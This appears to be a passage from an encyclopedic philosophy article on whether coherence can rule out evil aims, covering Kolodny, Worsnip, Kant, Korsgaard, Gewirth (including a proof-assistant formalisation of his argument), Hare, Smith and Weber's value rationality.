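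The wide-scope version also has a problem with timing. It has to concern attitudes held at the same time, so Ava counts as irrational even during the moment she needs to adjust hers, which seems harsh. Allowing a delay creates a different problem. Suppose the requirement were that if she believes on Monday that she ought to do something, she must intend it by Tuesday. By Tuesday she couldn't change what she believed on Monday, so she could comply only by forming the intention.

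### Attitudes the agent can't give up

If Ava can't give up her belief, she can become coherent only by intending to extinguish human life. If she has a reason to be coherent, and a reason to do something is also a reason to do whatever is necessary for it, then she has a reason to intend to extinguish human life. The wide-scope version was supposed to prevent this result.

One response is to deny that a reason to pursue an end is always a reason to take the necessary means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on instrumental rationality describes someone who has reason to improve the policy of a college. Any change needs unanimous approval, and an old don resists every change, so the only way to improve the policy is to kill him. Many people would deny that there is any reason to kill the don. Others say that there is one, but that the reasons against killing him outweigh it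 so heavily that mentioning it sounds odd.

If they are right, Ava may have a feeble reason to intend to extinguish human life, and overwhelming reasons not to. That is less alarming than saying that she ought to intend it, but it still lets her incoherence count in favour of planning a massacre. Michael Bratman tried to avoid this by arguing that people have reason to be coherent because coherence is part of governing one's own life, and that this reason doesn't apply when someone has an attitude she can't change. Kolodny concluded, more radically, that people needn't have any reason to be coherent. If Ava has no such reason, the demand for coherence gives her no reason to intend the means to her end.

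### Why be coherent?

Kolodny's 2005 article is titled "Why Be Rational?". It makes sense to ask why anyone should be coherent, especially someone like Jo. It would be odd to ask the same about substantive rationality, because nobody needs a further reason to do what there is most reason to do.

On many answers, coherence is necessary for something else, such as being an agent at all or being a person whom others can understand. These answers support being coherent in general better than they support being coherent in each case. A man who intends to buy milk, knows that he must leave now, and stays on the sofa is incoherent, but he is still an agent and his wife still understands him. A tendency to be coherent may be useful, but it doesn't follow that there is a reason to be coherent every time. Even the tendency's usefulness is questionable, since people can restore coherence by giving up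 a good attitude as easily as a bad one.

Kolodny also doubted that coherence has any role in deliberation. A woman who wonders whether it will rain looks at the clouds and the forecast, and doesn't normally ask whether believing in rain would make her more coherent. A reason to be coherent as such would also have to apply to beliefs and intentions together. That is puzzling, because evidence supports a belief, while something good about the act usually supports an intention.

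If people have no reason to be coherent, we need to explain why they take a charge of incoherence seriously. Kolodny argued that the charge draws their attention to something they already think they have reason to do. The man on the sofa thinks he has reason to get up, or else to forget about the milk, and being told "you're being irrational" reminds him of it. Because he may be wrong about his reasons, the charge only seems to give him one.

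This explanation doesn't cover every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who intends to kill her boss and believes she must poison the office coffee to do it. She knows she ought to give up the murder, but she instead forms the intention to poison the coffee. She gets no credit on Kolodny's account, because she is going against her own view of her reasons. Yet she seems to have met one requirement, since she now intends the means to her end.

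Raz describes a would-be killer who fails to take the means to his end as irrational in the same way as someone who fails to take the means to a worthy end, though "perhaps luckily" so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he regarded incoherence as a sign that a person's rational capacities aren't working properly, just as poor eyesight is a sign of a problem with the eyes. Good eyesight is valuable because it generally helps people, but there is nothing good about it when an assassin uses it to kill. Similarly, if a man can't give up his intention to kill his boss, there is nothing valuable about his skill at working out how to do it.

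This account sensibly implies that Jo is functioning badly, even though this is very lucky for Jay. The main objection is that people who notice their own incoherence feel they must change something, whereas a short-sighted person can accept that her eyes are poor without feeling she must do anything. Raz's defenders could answer that this feeling is just the capacity operating. A person's wish to resolve a contradiction might be like her eyes refocusing, which happens whether or not she has a reason to see clearly.

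### Explaining coherence by reasons

In *Review of Fitting Things Together*, a discussion of a 2021 book by Worsnip, Kiesewetter defends a different view, that incoherence is irrational because it guarantees that the person has failed to respond to her reasons somewhere. Errol Lord shares this view in outline. Someone who believes that a shop is open and also that it is closed must have misjudged the evidence, since no evidence could support both beliefs. If the madman intends a nuclear war but refuses to intend to press the button, his mistake is intending the war. If this view is right, there is no need to posit a separate reason to be coherent.

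People can be incoherent even when each of their attitudes is reasonable on its own. Suppose a woman has good enough reason to go to the supermarket today and equally good reason to stay at home, and she knows she can get there only by bike. It is reasonable for her to intend to go, and it is also reasonable for her not to intend to get on her bike. But she is incoherent if she intends to go without intending to get on her bike.

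Kiesewetter suggests that she risks wasting time and effort if she keeps an intention that she won't carry out. Lord suggests that her intention to go changes her reasons. If a shopper decides on the left of two equally good cans of beans, the decision may give the shopper more reason to reach for that one. Lord's suggestion lets intentions create reasons, but it doesn't have to help Jo, since her decision isn't breaking a tie between equally good options when she chooses between killing Jay and leaving him alone.

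Circular preferences, for A over B, B over C and C over A, are another problem case, because the three options may be so different in kind that a person's reasons allow each preference. Kiesewetter replies that it isn't clear such preferences are irrational unless the person also believes that A is better than B, B better than C and C better than A, which her reasons could not support. He adds that she has a prudential reason not to choose by these preferences, since a clever trader could use them to take her money.

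In *The Normativity of Rationality* (2017), Kiesewetter counts people as irrational only when their attitudes guarantee a failure to respond to reasons. Worsnip objects that this definition is too lenient on someone who intends to start a nuclear war. One can imagine a situation in which a nuclear war would do more good than harm, so the intention alone doesn't guarantee a failure. On Kiesewetter's definition, the intention therefore isn't irrational even in the actual world, where the war would be a catastrophe.

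Worsnip then supposes, for the sake of argument, that people must always do whatever produces the most good, no matter who benefits. A man who chose a benefit for his cousin over a slightly larger one for a stranger would go against his reasons in every possible situation. His intention would therefore be irrational, but the intention to start a nuclear war would not.

Kiesewetter could accept these verdicts and reply that "irrational" is a special kind of criticism, and that a warmonger is open to much harsher ones. But the definition has the same effect on beliefs, where this reply is less convincing. The evidence could have supported a flat earth, so someone who believes in a flat earth today, despite knowing what scientists say, would not be irrational either.

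Lord reaches a similar result with a different argument. He holds that rationality requires people to respond only to reasons that they know how to use, which excuses someone with no disposition to respond to moral reasons. Worsnip replies that it would also excuse a flat-earther who thinks the scientists are all part of a conspiracy, since the flat-earther isn't disposed to treat what they say as evidence.

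### Worsnip's dualism

Worsnip's own view, dualism, is that structural and substantive rationality are both genuine kinds of rationality and that neither can be explained in terms of the other. The flat-earther with a consistent conspiracy theory is structurally rational but substantively irrational.

Worsnip uses the distinction to find a gap in Foot's argument about the villain. Foot reasoned that if morality gave everyone reasons, it would be irrational to defy it, and that since a villain need not be irrational, morality doesn't give everyone reasons. Her first premise is plausible only if "irrational" means failing to respond to reasons. But her evidence that a villain need not be irrational was that he needn't frustrate his own purposes, which shows only that he may be coherent. Worsnip finds the same shift of meaning in Bernard Williams's claim that it is "bluff" to call a cruel man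 irrational for ignoring reasons that nothing in his motives supports. This removes two influential arguments against the idea that morality gives everyone reasons, though it doesn't prove the idea.

He also argues that dualism explains a case that Foot and Williams can't. Ben wants never to do anything wrong. Suppose that eating meat is wrong because of the suffering it causes to animals. Ben knows about the suffering but believes, without good grounds, that it doesn't matter much, so he eats meat. Even on a desire-based theory, he has a reason not to, because he wants to avoid doing wrong. Yet in one sense he doesn't seem irrational. Since he does have a reason not to eat meat, the natural explanation is that his attitudes are coherent.

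Kiesewetter accepts that cases of this kind show that coherence and responding to reasons are different, but he replies that reasons might still explain why incoherence is irrational. He also asks what the two kinds of rationality have in common. If they share nothing, dualism may be little more than a decision to use "rationality" in two senses, and it would hardly differ from Broome's view, which uses the word only for coherence.

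Worsnip's 2021 book also offers an answer to Kolodny's question. Way (2022), in a review also titled *Fitting Things Together*, explains this answer by looking at how people deliberate. Someone who is thinking about going to the shops and knows she can only get there by bike compares cycling there with staying at home. She doesn't consider going without cycling. Worsnip suggests that she leaves this option out because it would be incoherent, and that incoherence is a reason to leave it out. If so, coherence matters to deliberation by limiting the options, even though she doesn't think about coherence when she weighs them.

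Way thinks there may be a simpler explanation. If he can attend a conference in Auckland only by flying there, he doesn't consider attending without flying, because the facts about travel are enough to rule it out. He needn't think about coherence. Kiesewetter compares Worsnip's reasons with supposed reasons to be grammatical. People usually have reason to speak grammatically, because they want others to understand them. It is much less plausible that breaking a rule of grammar is always a reason against saying something, even when everyone would understand it.

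Way would prefer to say that the incoherence of a combination is itself a reason against having it. Structural rationality would then be one way of responding to reasons, which would explain what it has in common with substantive rationality. But this view gives Ava a reason not to combine her belief with the lack of an intention, and if she can't give up the belief, the argument about necessary means may apply again. Worsnip's version is safer here because it gives her reasons only about how to deliberate. Darwall's distinction between incoherence and ignoring a reason is currently better supported than any of these accounts of why coherence matters.

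### Giving up a destructive aim

Jo could become coherent in several ways. She could form the intention to use the cleaver, change her mind about which way of killing Jay is the most violent, or give up the plan to kill him. If the requirement is wide-scope, all of these satisfy it equally. If a friend who wants to save Jay tells her that her plan is inconsistent, she might agree and resolve the inconsistency by deciding to use the cleaver.

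To persuade Jo to give up the plan, the friend would have to appeal to something other than consistency, such as what the attack would do to Jay. If that is a reason for her to stop, substantive rationality requires her to abandon the murder, and structural rationality allows her to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that wide-scope requirements make conflicts between the two kinds of rationality less likely because they leave open which attitude to revise. But they leave this open even when one of the attitudes is an intention to kill. If Jo already intends to use the cleaver, she meets the requirement and can carry out the murder without violating it.

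## Arguments that consistency commits every agent to morality

Jo can be coherent and still murder Jay because the requirement on means and ends covers only her end, her means and a belief that connects them. Some philosophers think that an evil aim conflicts with commitments people take on just by acting. If they are right, the nuclear madman has overlooked an inconsistency that he can remove only by giving up his war, and someone could point it out to him without assuming anything about what is good. This approach is modeled on Immanuel Kant's, and the American philosopher Alan Gewirth worked it out in the most detail.

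### The lying promise

In his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant proposed a test for what he called maxims. A maxim is the policy behind an act, including what the person does and why. On Kant's test, people may act on a maxim only if they could also will it as a universal law, so that everyone acted on it. One of his examples is a man who needs money and knows that nobody will lend him any unless he promises to repay it, which he can't do. The test goes as follows:

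1. State the man's maxim: "When I need money, I will borrow it and promise to repay it, though I know I won't."
2. Imagine a world in which everyone who needs money does this, and everyone knows it.
3. Ask whether the man could get money this way in that world. He couldn't, because lenders would laugh at such promises.
4. Ask whether he could will both his maxim and that world. He couldn't, because he would be willing that a promise get him money and also that such promises get nobody any money.

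Kant thought that some maxims pass this test but fail a further one. A rich man who never helps anyone could get by in a world where nobody helps anyone, but Kant argued that he couldn't will such a world, because he might need help one day.

The test works well against people who rely on others to be more honest than they are, but innocent people also seem to fail it. A commuter who leaves home at six to avoid the traffic couldn't avoid it if everyone left at six. Kantians can reply that her real maxim is to travel when the roads are quiet, which everyone could adopt. The liar might then try to redescribe his maxim too, perhaps as making lying promises only on his fortieth birthday. But he would have told the same lie a day later, so that isn't the maxim he is acting on.

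The madman is a harder case for Kant. His maxim is to start a nuclear war as soon as he can, and if everyone acted on it, the war he wants would probably start sooner. He might be unable to will such a world if he cared enough about his own safety, but he cares more about the war.

Step 4 also has a gap. The liar wants other people to keep their promises and wants to break his own, and these two wants are consistent. He is inconsistent only if he must will for everyone what he wills for himself. In the last part of the *Groundwork*, Kant tried to show that the liar must. He argued that rational beings have to think of themselves as free, and that a free will must follow a law that doesn't come from its desires. He thought the only such law was to act on maxims that could be laws for everyone.

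Kant later gave up this kind of argument. Korsgaard points out that in his second *Critique* he held that a deduction of the moral law was neither necessary nor possible, and called morality a "fact of reason". On this view, people find that morality binds them, and nobody needs to derive it from premises that an amoralist already accepts.

### Korsgaard on taking the means

Kant thought the demand to take the means to one's ends needed no special discussion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he applied it to a doctor who wants to cure a patient and to a poisoner who wants to kill a victim. Christine Korsgaard argued in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997) that this demand does need explaining, and that people can't accept it without accepting other demands of reason.

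Suppose a man sets out on Monday to write a novel, and by Thursday he would rather watch television. If his end is just whatever he wants most, then on Thursday his end is to watch television, and he isn't failing to take the means to it. He can be failing only if he is still bound to write the novel when he doesn't feel like it. Korsgaard concluded that willing an end is committing oneself to it, and that the man must see some reason for writing the novel beyond having wanted to on Monday. She argued that people wouldn't be required to take the means to any end unless there were principles for which ends to adopt. If she is right, followers of Hume can't hold that instrumental rationality is the only kind of practical rationality.

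The main objection is that people can pursue ends they see no reason for. A gambler may think there is nothing good about another night at the casino and still intend to go. He is instrumentally rational if he draws out cash and looks up the last bus, but not if he forgets the cash. R. Jay Wallace has pressed this objection. His *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason* (2001) describes a "moralizing tendency" in thinking about instrumental reason, which comes from noticing that people needn't take the means to everything they happen to desire.

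In *Against All Reason?*, Stephen Finlay doubts that there is an instrumental norm for Korsgaard to explain. He argues that people must be able to violate a genuine norm, and that others must be able to reasonably expect them to follow it. He finds that some versions of the instrumental norm meet the first condition and some meet the second, but none meets both.

Even if Korsgaard's argument works, it shows only that people must see their ends as worth pursuing. The madman may meet this condition, since he may believe that a war would purify the world. Korsgaard tried to get further in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). She argued that people treat their ends as worth pursuing because they have chosen them, so they must value their own capacity to choose. They must then value the same capacity in everyone else. G. A. Cohen objected with the example of a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength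 and honour and feels bound by it. Korsgaard replied that if the Mafioso reflected long enough, he would see that his code conflicts with the value of humanity. But he might value his own capacity to choose without thinking that he must value everyone else's equally, much as a mother values her own child.

### Gewirth's argument

Gewirth tried to supply this missing step in *Reason and Morality* (1978). He wrote the argument in the first person because each line is something that an agent has to accept from his own point of view. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* mentions a burglar as someone who has a purpose and thinks it good. His version of the argument would run like this:

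1. I am breaking into this house to get the silver.
2. Getting the silver is good, at least by my own standards, or I wouldn't be doing it.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve this purpose or any other.
4. So I must have freedom and well-being.
5. So I have a right to them, and other people ought not to interfere with them.
6. I have this right simply because I am an agent with purposes.
7. So every agent has the same right, including the owner of the silver.

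Freedom here means controlling one's own behaviour by informed and unforced choices. Well-being includes life, health and food, and whatever else people need to keep their ability to act undiminished, such as not having their belongings stolen. The burglar therefore violates a right that he has to recognize. Gewirth called the conclusion the Principle of Generic Consistency, which requires agents to respect the rights of the people they affect as well as their own.

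As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the argument is meant to prove that every rational agent must hold that all agents have rights, rather than that anyone actually has them. Proving this would be enough to show that the burglar is inconsistent.

The argument depends mostly on the move from step 4 to step 5, which Gewirth defends by contradiction in *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?* Suppose the burglar denies that he has a right to freedom and well-being. Then he must deny that other people ought to leave his freedom and well-being alone, so he must accept that they may take them away. He must therefore accept that it is permissible for him not to have them. But he has already said that he must have them, so he can't deny the right without contradicting himself.

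For step 6, Beyleveld (2011), in *The Principle of Generic Consistency as the Supreme Principle of Human Rights*, imagines an agent, Albert, who thinks he has the right only because of some special feature, such as his height or nationality. This implies that he would lose the right if he lost that feature. But he would still be an agent and would still have to claim the right, so being an agent must be enough. Brenda, who is also an agent, therefore has the right too.

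### The argument in a proof assistant

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018), in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, put Gewirth's argument into Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Their first version proved that each agent must say "I have a right to my freedom and well-being". In 2019 they added a stronger version, in which each agent must say that every agent has this right.

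They combined two existing logics. One is a logic of obligation that can handle duties created by breaking another duty, such as a duty to apologize for an insult. The other is David Kaplan's logic of words like "I", in which "I am here now" is true whenever anyone says it, although nobody has to be where they are. Gewirth's conclusion is meant to be unavoidable in a similar way for any agent who considers it.

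The formal version includes premises that Gewirth stated himself. Whatever an agent acts for is good for that agent, whatever he needs for a good purpose is also good for him, and he needs freedom and well-being for every purpose. But the conclusion didn't follow from these alone. In *Theory GewirthArgument*, the commented file that contains the proof, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller identify further premises that they added:

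- Anyone who is an agent is essentially an agent.
- If something is possible, and by its very nature good for an agent, then it ought to be the case.
- If something ought to be the case, then it ought to be possible.

They also needed an account of interference, on which someone interferes with a state of affairs if and only if it can't come about. They assumed that freedom and well-being are possible but not guaranteed, because in their logic nothing impossible or inevitable can be obligatory.

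Write F for "I have freedom and well-being", O for "it ought to be the case that" and ◊ for "it is possible that". The central part of the proof is then

F is necessarily good for me → O(F) → O(◊F) → O(nobody interferes with F) → I have a right to F.

The first two arrows depend on the second and third added premises, and the next arrow depends on the account of interference. The last arrow holds by definition, because in this system having a right just means that nobody ought to interfere.

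Isabelle can check the whole proof on an ordinary laptop in under a second. Another program found a model with one individual and two possible worlds in which all the axioms are true, so the axioms don't contradict each other.

The proof establishes that the conclusion follows from these premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of them. It doesn't establish that the premises are true, or that the symbols mean what Gewirth meant. For example, the account of interference is false if read literally, since a landslide can make someone's well-being impossible without anybody interfering. Proofs that a system is safe have the same limits. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, say they were only trying to show that a computer can represent a theory this complex, not to defend Gewirth's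 theory.

Gewirth claimed that an amoralist contradicts himself, so every premise has to be not only true but also impossible for any agent to coherently deny. If the burglar can reject one of the added premises without contradiction, the proof doesn't show that he is inconsistent.

This also matters for András Kornai's 2014 proposal that Gewirth's principle could keep an artificial general intelligence safe. He reasoned that a system that recognized itself and humans as agents would have to respect human rights or contradict itself. If a consistent system could reject the added premises, its designers would have to build them in. They would then be relying on a moral principle they had given the system as well as on its consistency.

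### From a need to a right

Critics mostly attack Gewirth's move from a need to a right, or his extension of the right to everyone. Martin Golding argued that "I must have freedom and well-being" doesn't contradict "It is permissible that I not have them". Suppose a passenger on a sinking ship will drown unless she gets the last seat in the lifeboat. She can say that she must have the seat and also admit that the other passengers are allowed to take it, because her "must" only expresses her need.

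Gewirth replied that both statements express practical requirements based on the agent's own purposes. On that reading they do conflict, but then it is hard to see why the other passengers should care, since her purposes aren't theirs.

Golding also pointed out that an amoralist can refuse to talk about rights and permissions. A swimmer wants a shark to leave him alone, but he doesn't think that it ought to leave him alone or that it is permitted to bite him. An amoralist might think of other people in the same way. Gewirth had already raised this objection in his book and answered it with another argument. An amoralist whose life is in danger must at least accept "I ought to do whatever will save me". Gewirth inferred that the amoralist must also accept "I ought to be free to do it", and so "Other people ought not to stop me".

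The premise that whatever ought to be the case ought to be possible plays the same part in the formal proof, and it is doubtful when "ought" depends on someone's purposes. A striker who wants to win ought to shoot, but it doesn't follow that the goalkeeper ought not to stop her. Gewirth could reply that nobody needs to score goals to be an agent. But suppose two castaways each need the only bottle of water to survive. Each ought to grab it for the sake of his own survival, but it would be strange for either to conclude that the other ought to let him have it.

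The formal version does not address this difficulty. Its symbol for goodness always specifies the agent for whom something is good, but its symbol for obligation doesn't specify anyone. The premise that turns a necessary good into an obligation therefore moves from what is good for Albert to what simply ought to be the case, which is the step Golding's amoralist refuses to accept.

If Albert's claim depends on his own purposes, extending it to everyone doesn't help Brenda much. He must admit that she has as much ground for her demand as he has for his. But he can agree that she will tell him to leave her alone, and that this makes sense from her point of view, without doing what she asks.

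Beyleveld has a newer reply to people who doubt the move from a need to a right. Suppose Albert happened to be impartial, and took the same attitude to Brenda's needs as he must take to his own. He would then have to grant her rights, so Beyleveld concludes that Albert's attitude to his own needs must already amount to claiming rights for himself. But Albert must accept only that he himself ought to protect his own needs. If he treated Brenda's needs the same way, he would accept that he ought to protect hers too. Neither commits him to thinking that Brenda ought to protect his.

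Step 3 has a problem too. Donald Regan argues that an agent needn't value a freedom nearly as broad as Gewirth supposes. The madman needs only enough freedom to reach the button and enough health to last until he presses it. If agents claimed only what their own purposes required, they would claim different things, and their claims would often clash. *Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights* (2024) answers that a prudent agent must identify with the role of an agent in general, whose purposes could be anything. That makes sense for a student who doesn't know what she will want at forty, but the madman doesn't expect to want anything after the war, so the same reason doesn't apply to him.

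### Hare's fanatic

R. M. Hare started from moral language instead of action. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), he held that anyone who says what someone ought to do is prescribing it for every similar case, including one in which the speaker and the other person change places. Suppose a man who owes money is thinking of sending his own debtor to prison. If he says he ought to do it, he must accept that his creditor ought to do the same to him. He doesn't want that, so he will probably take back what he said.

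This works only because the man doesn't want to go to prison. Hare imagined a Nazi who thinks that all Jews should die and then finds out that he is a Jew himself. Most people would drop the principle at this point, but the fanatic says that he should die too. Hare admitted that the fanatic isn't inconsistent, and took comfort in there being very few people like that.

Hare tried to do better in *Moral Thinking* (1981), arguing that we fully know what a victim is suffering only if we want, as strongly as the victim does, not to suffer it if we were in the victim's place. The fanatic then has to weigh these preferences against his own. If his ideal has a strength of 50 and each of ten victims has a preference of strength 10 against it, he must give way, because their preferences total 100. If his ideal had a strength of 200, Hare's theory would imply that he should act on it, though Hare doubted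 that anyone wants anything that much. His premise about knowledge is also doubtful. A skilled torturer may know very well what his victim is feeling without wanting the torture to stop if they changed places.

Gewirth's argument would be stronger here if its earlier steps worked. On Beyleveld's version, an agent has to claim freedom and well-being only if he is unwilling to accept damage to his own ability to act, and he can waive his right to them. A fanatic who is willing to die could then waive his own right to life but not his victims', so the madman's willingness to die in his own war wouldn't justify killing people who want to live.

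### Why be an agent?

David Enoch asked why anyone should care about contradicting the claim that he is an agent. Korsgaard, Gewirth and others try to derive norms from what it takes to be an agent, an approach called constitutivism. In "Agency, Shmagency" (2006), Enoch imagined someone who is happy to be a "shmagent" instead, someone very like an agent but without the aims or commitments that supposedly lead to morality. Moving a bishop straight forward is illegal in chess, but that only matters to people who have a reason to play chess. The shmagent similarly asks what reason he has to be an agent.

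The usual reply is that people can stop playing chess but can't stop being agents. Anyone who asks whether to be an agent is already acting as one by trying to decide what to do. Enoch didn't think this was enough, because someone who had to play chess might still see no reason to play it properly.

Other constitutivists think they don't need to provide what Enoch asks for. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* argues that the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if nobody had a further reason to be an agent. That seems fair, since every theory of reasons has to stop giving further reasons at some point. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) argues that philosophers have overestimated the objection because both sides are wrong about where the authority of agency's norm comes from.

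Both replies still face a difficulty about how much "agency" includes. If being an agent just means doing things for purposes, the madman can't avoid being one, but he can apparently be one without caring about anyone else. If it also means being committed to respecting other people, morality follows easily, but the madman can say he isn't an agent in that sense and still start the war.

### Would ideally coherent agents agree?

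Michael Smith gave a different argument in *The Moral Problem* (1994). On his theory, a person has reason to do whatever they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational. A fully rational person has all the relevant true beliefs, no false ones, and desires that are as coherent and unified as possible. Bernard Williams held a similar view, but thought that people with different motives could end up with different reasons. Smith claimed that all fully rational agents would converge on the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances. If he was right, Caligula would stop wanting to torture people as he became more coherent.

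Smith's evidence came partly from how people argue. When they disagree about a moral question, they offer each other reasons as if there were one answer to find, and on some questions, such as slavery, these arguments have helped produce wide agreement. But the people who came to agree were all humans with broadly similar feelings, so their agreement is weak evidence about what every possible agent would want.

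A more basic objection is that an incoherent person can usually become coherent in several ways. Suppose a mother accepts all of these:

- A: Every child's good is equally important.
- B: I should spend my savings where they will do the most important good.
- C: I should spend my savings on my son's piano lessons.

She knows that the money would do more good for children elsewhere, so she can't consistently accept all three, though she could accept any two. Three mothers who begin with the same views could therefore end up with A and B, A and C, or B and C, and each would be coherent. People who begin with different views have even less reason to end up agreeing.

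Smith thought the demand for unity would narrow these choices, because a general desire can explain and support several particular ones. But a general desire can be terrible. If Caligula enjoys the suffering of his rivals, his slaves and his dinner guests, he can unify his desires by wanting everyone to suffer. Smith needed some reason why a fully coherent set of desires couldn't be like Caligula's, and Sharon Street's coherent eccentrics suggest that it could.

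In 2013, Smith argued that an ideal agent relies on her later self to finish her reasoning and carry out her plans, so she must want not to interfere with her own future ability to think and act. Smith added that it would be arbitrary to want this only for herself, so she must want not to interfere with anyone's. But the distinction is not arbitrary, because her later self will carry out her plans, while a stranger may be trying to stop them.

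### What a successful argument would need

An argument that the madman is inconsistent would have to start from a premise he can't give up while trying to start a war. Gewirth's premise, that the madman acts for a purpose he thinks worth achieving, comes close. Kant's doesn't, unless the madman must will his maxim for everyone.

The argument would then have to show why other people's purposes must count for something in the madman's decisions. It couldn't assume that they matter, since he denies this, and it wouldn't be enough to show that his victims have similar demands of their own. No step could depend on a premise that he can coherently reject, even if the premise is true and a computer has checked the proof.

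It would also have to show that he must give up his war rather than his claim to a right. If he claims a right for himself and denies it to everyone else, he could become consistent by dropping the claim. Gewirth said that no agent can drop it, because anyone who acts has to claim the right. His argument therefore depends on the step from needing something to claiming a right to it, and nobody has shown that this step follows from consistency alone.

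An argument that did all this would prove that no fully consistent agent could keep the madman's aim, but not that an agent with such an aim must be bad at pursuing it. The madman's war would be inconsistent with what he is committed to thinking about other people's rights, but he could overlook this for his whole life and still find the right button.

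## Weber on purposive and value rationality

Max Weber (1864–1920), one of the founders of sociology, wanted to explain what people do, not to refute their aims, and he thought this required knowing what their acts mean to them. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (Weber, 1947), the English translation of the first part of his *Economy and Society*, he left the question of whether that meaning is correct to ethics and logic. When he called an act rational, he was describing how someone came to do it, so he could use the word for acts he found appalling.

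### Four types of action

Weber sorted actions by what guides them:

- In purposive rationality (*Zweckrationalität*), a person weighs ends, means and side effects against each other.
- In value rationality (*Wertrationalität*), a person acts from a conscious belief in the value of the act itself, whatever its success.
- In affectual action, an emotion moves the person.
- In traditional action, the person follows a long-standing habit.

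Suppose two captains stay on their sinking ships. The first has worked out that the passengers will be calmer if they can see him on the bridge, that nobody else can direct the crew as well, and that he has a fair chance of getting off at the end. He is purposively rational, and would leave at once if he could do the job better from a lifeboat. The second is value-rational, and stays because he believes that honour forbids a captain to outlive his ship. The two might act identically until the last passenger has gone, but the second will remain aboard after that, even though this helps nobody.

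The captain might also stay because he is frozen with grief, or because captains always have and he doesn't think of doing anything else. Value-rational action resembles acting from grief in that neither is done for the sake of some further result. Weber thought they differed because a value-rational person has spelled out what he is committed to and plans his conduct around it. He also thought real acts nearly always mixed the four types.

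Purposive rationality requires a person to choose suitable means to an end and to compare that end with other things she wants. Weber described two ways to make the comparison. She can rank her ends by some absolute value, in which case only her choice of means is purposively rational. Or she can take her wants as given, put them in order of urgency and satisfy as many as she can, starting with the most urgent. For example, a woman with a small pay rise might fix her boiler first, then her teeth, and go on holiday if any money is left. The second way is much like the desire-based picture of rationality that economists use.

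Weber wrote that absolute values are always irrational from the purposive point of view, and that acting on a value is more irrational the more absolute it is. For example, a captain who thinks only of honour no longer considers what his death will do to his children.

### Commitment to any cause

Weber's examples of value rationality include people who act on what they think duty, beauty, a religious call or personal loyalty requires, whatever happens to them as a result, and people devoted to a cause "no matter in what it consists". The term doesn't imply that these people are rational about their values or that their values are good. A nurse who won't abandon her patients during an epidemic can be value-rational, and so can an inquisitor who burns heretics because he thinks God commands it.

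Weber gave some forms of belief in the rights of man as an example of "rationalistic fanaticism". He mentioned them because people who reject such a belief find it hard to understand from the inside, not because he ranked it below other beliefs.

In the philosophers' terms, value rationality is therefore much closer to structural than to substantive rationality. The person's acts fit a value she consciously holds, but there may be no good reason to hold it. The nuclear madman would be value-rational if he thought starting a war was his sacred duty and didn't care about the consequences.

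Talcott Parsons, the American sociologist who edited the translation, pointed out in a note to Weber's definitions that in Weber's usage "value-rational" gradually comes to cover any system of ultimate ends, absolute or not, while "purposive" comes to mean little more than the choice of means. This matters because the broader sense of "value-rational" covers both refusing ever to kill and wanting a world without killing, which are different commitments. Someone with the first won't kill one person to prevent five murders, but someone with the second might.

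### Calculation and its results

Weber made another distinction for whole economies. He defined an economy's formal rationality as the extent to which people can calculate in numbers and actually do so. Money makes this easiest. A firm that values everything it owns in money can compare the total at the start of the year with the total at the end, and can estimate in advance what each project will earn. Without money, it would have to compare lorries with cement and hours of work, which is much harder to do exactly.

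Weber used "substantive rationality" to mean how well an economy provides for some group of people, judged by a standard of value. He allowed any standard, listing equality, the preservation of class distinctions and the power of a state, particularly in war, and did not say which was right. Suppose a government starves its civilians to feed its army. Its economy may be substantively rational in Weber's sense by the standard of military power, but it isn't by the standard of equality. In the philosophers' sense, the government would be substantively rational only if there were good reason to do what it is doing.

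Formal rationality and good results can come apart even when nobody makes a mistake. Imagine that a sack of flour costs a miller 10 to produce. Hungry families nearby can scrape together 12 for it, but a maker of dog biscuits will pay 20. The miller's profit would be

12 − 10 = 2 from the families, or 20 − 10 = 10 from the biscuit maker,

so the flour goes to the dogs. His accounts are accurate. They record what people can pay, and the families' hunger affects them only as far as the families have money.

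Weber thought that the two kinds of rationality were always in conflict in principle, whatever standard of value one used, although they might often coincide in practice. He conceded that the money economy of recent decades had done rather well by the standard of keeping as many people as possible at a minimum level of subsistence. He argued that a planned economy could aim directly at feeding everyone, but that its planners would lose much of their ability to calculate if it abolished money and capital accounting. He regarded this as one of the main sources of the problems of socialism.

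### Conviction and responsibility

Weber returned to the question of consequences in *Politics as a Vocation*, a lecture he published in 1919. He distinguished an ethic of conviction (an "ethic of ultimate ends" in the English translation) from an ethic of responsibility.

Weber's example of the ethic of conviction is a syndicalist, a revolutionary trade unionist. Weber says that proving to this man that his next action will strengthen his enemies and make life worse for the workers won't make the slightest impression on him. If a well-meant act turns out badly, he blames the world, other people's stupidity or God. He feels responsible only for keeping the flame of protest alive. A politician with an ethic of responsibility thinks she must answer for any results she could have foreseen, including those caused by other people's laziness or selfishness. She has no right to assume that people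 will be better than they are.

Weber added that an ethic of conviction isn't the same as irresponsibility, or an ethic of responsibility the same as having no principles. But he thought the ethic of conviction was unstable in politics, where the decisive means is violence. To be consistent, people who hold it should reject every morally dangerous means. In practice, he observed, those who have just preached love against violence often call for one last act of force to end all violence. He compared them to officers who had told their soldiers before each offensive that this one would bring victory and peace. The preachers have switched from a rule about their own conduct to a goal for the world, and the goal seems important enough to excuse almost anything.

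Weber's ethic of responsibility does not ensure that a politician's cause is good. He insisted that a politician must serve some cause, and that the choice of cause is a matter of faith. A politician with a monstrous cause could foresee every death it would bring and accept responsibility for all of them. He also thought that no ethical system could determine when a good end justifies dangerous means.

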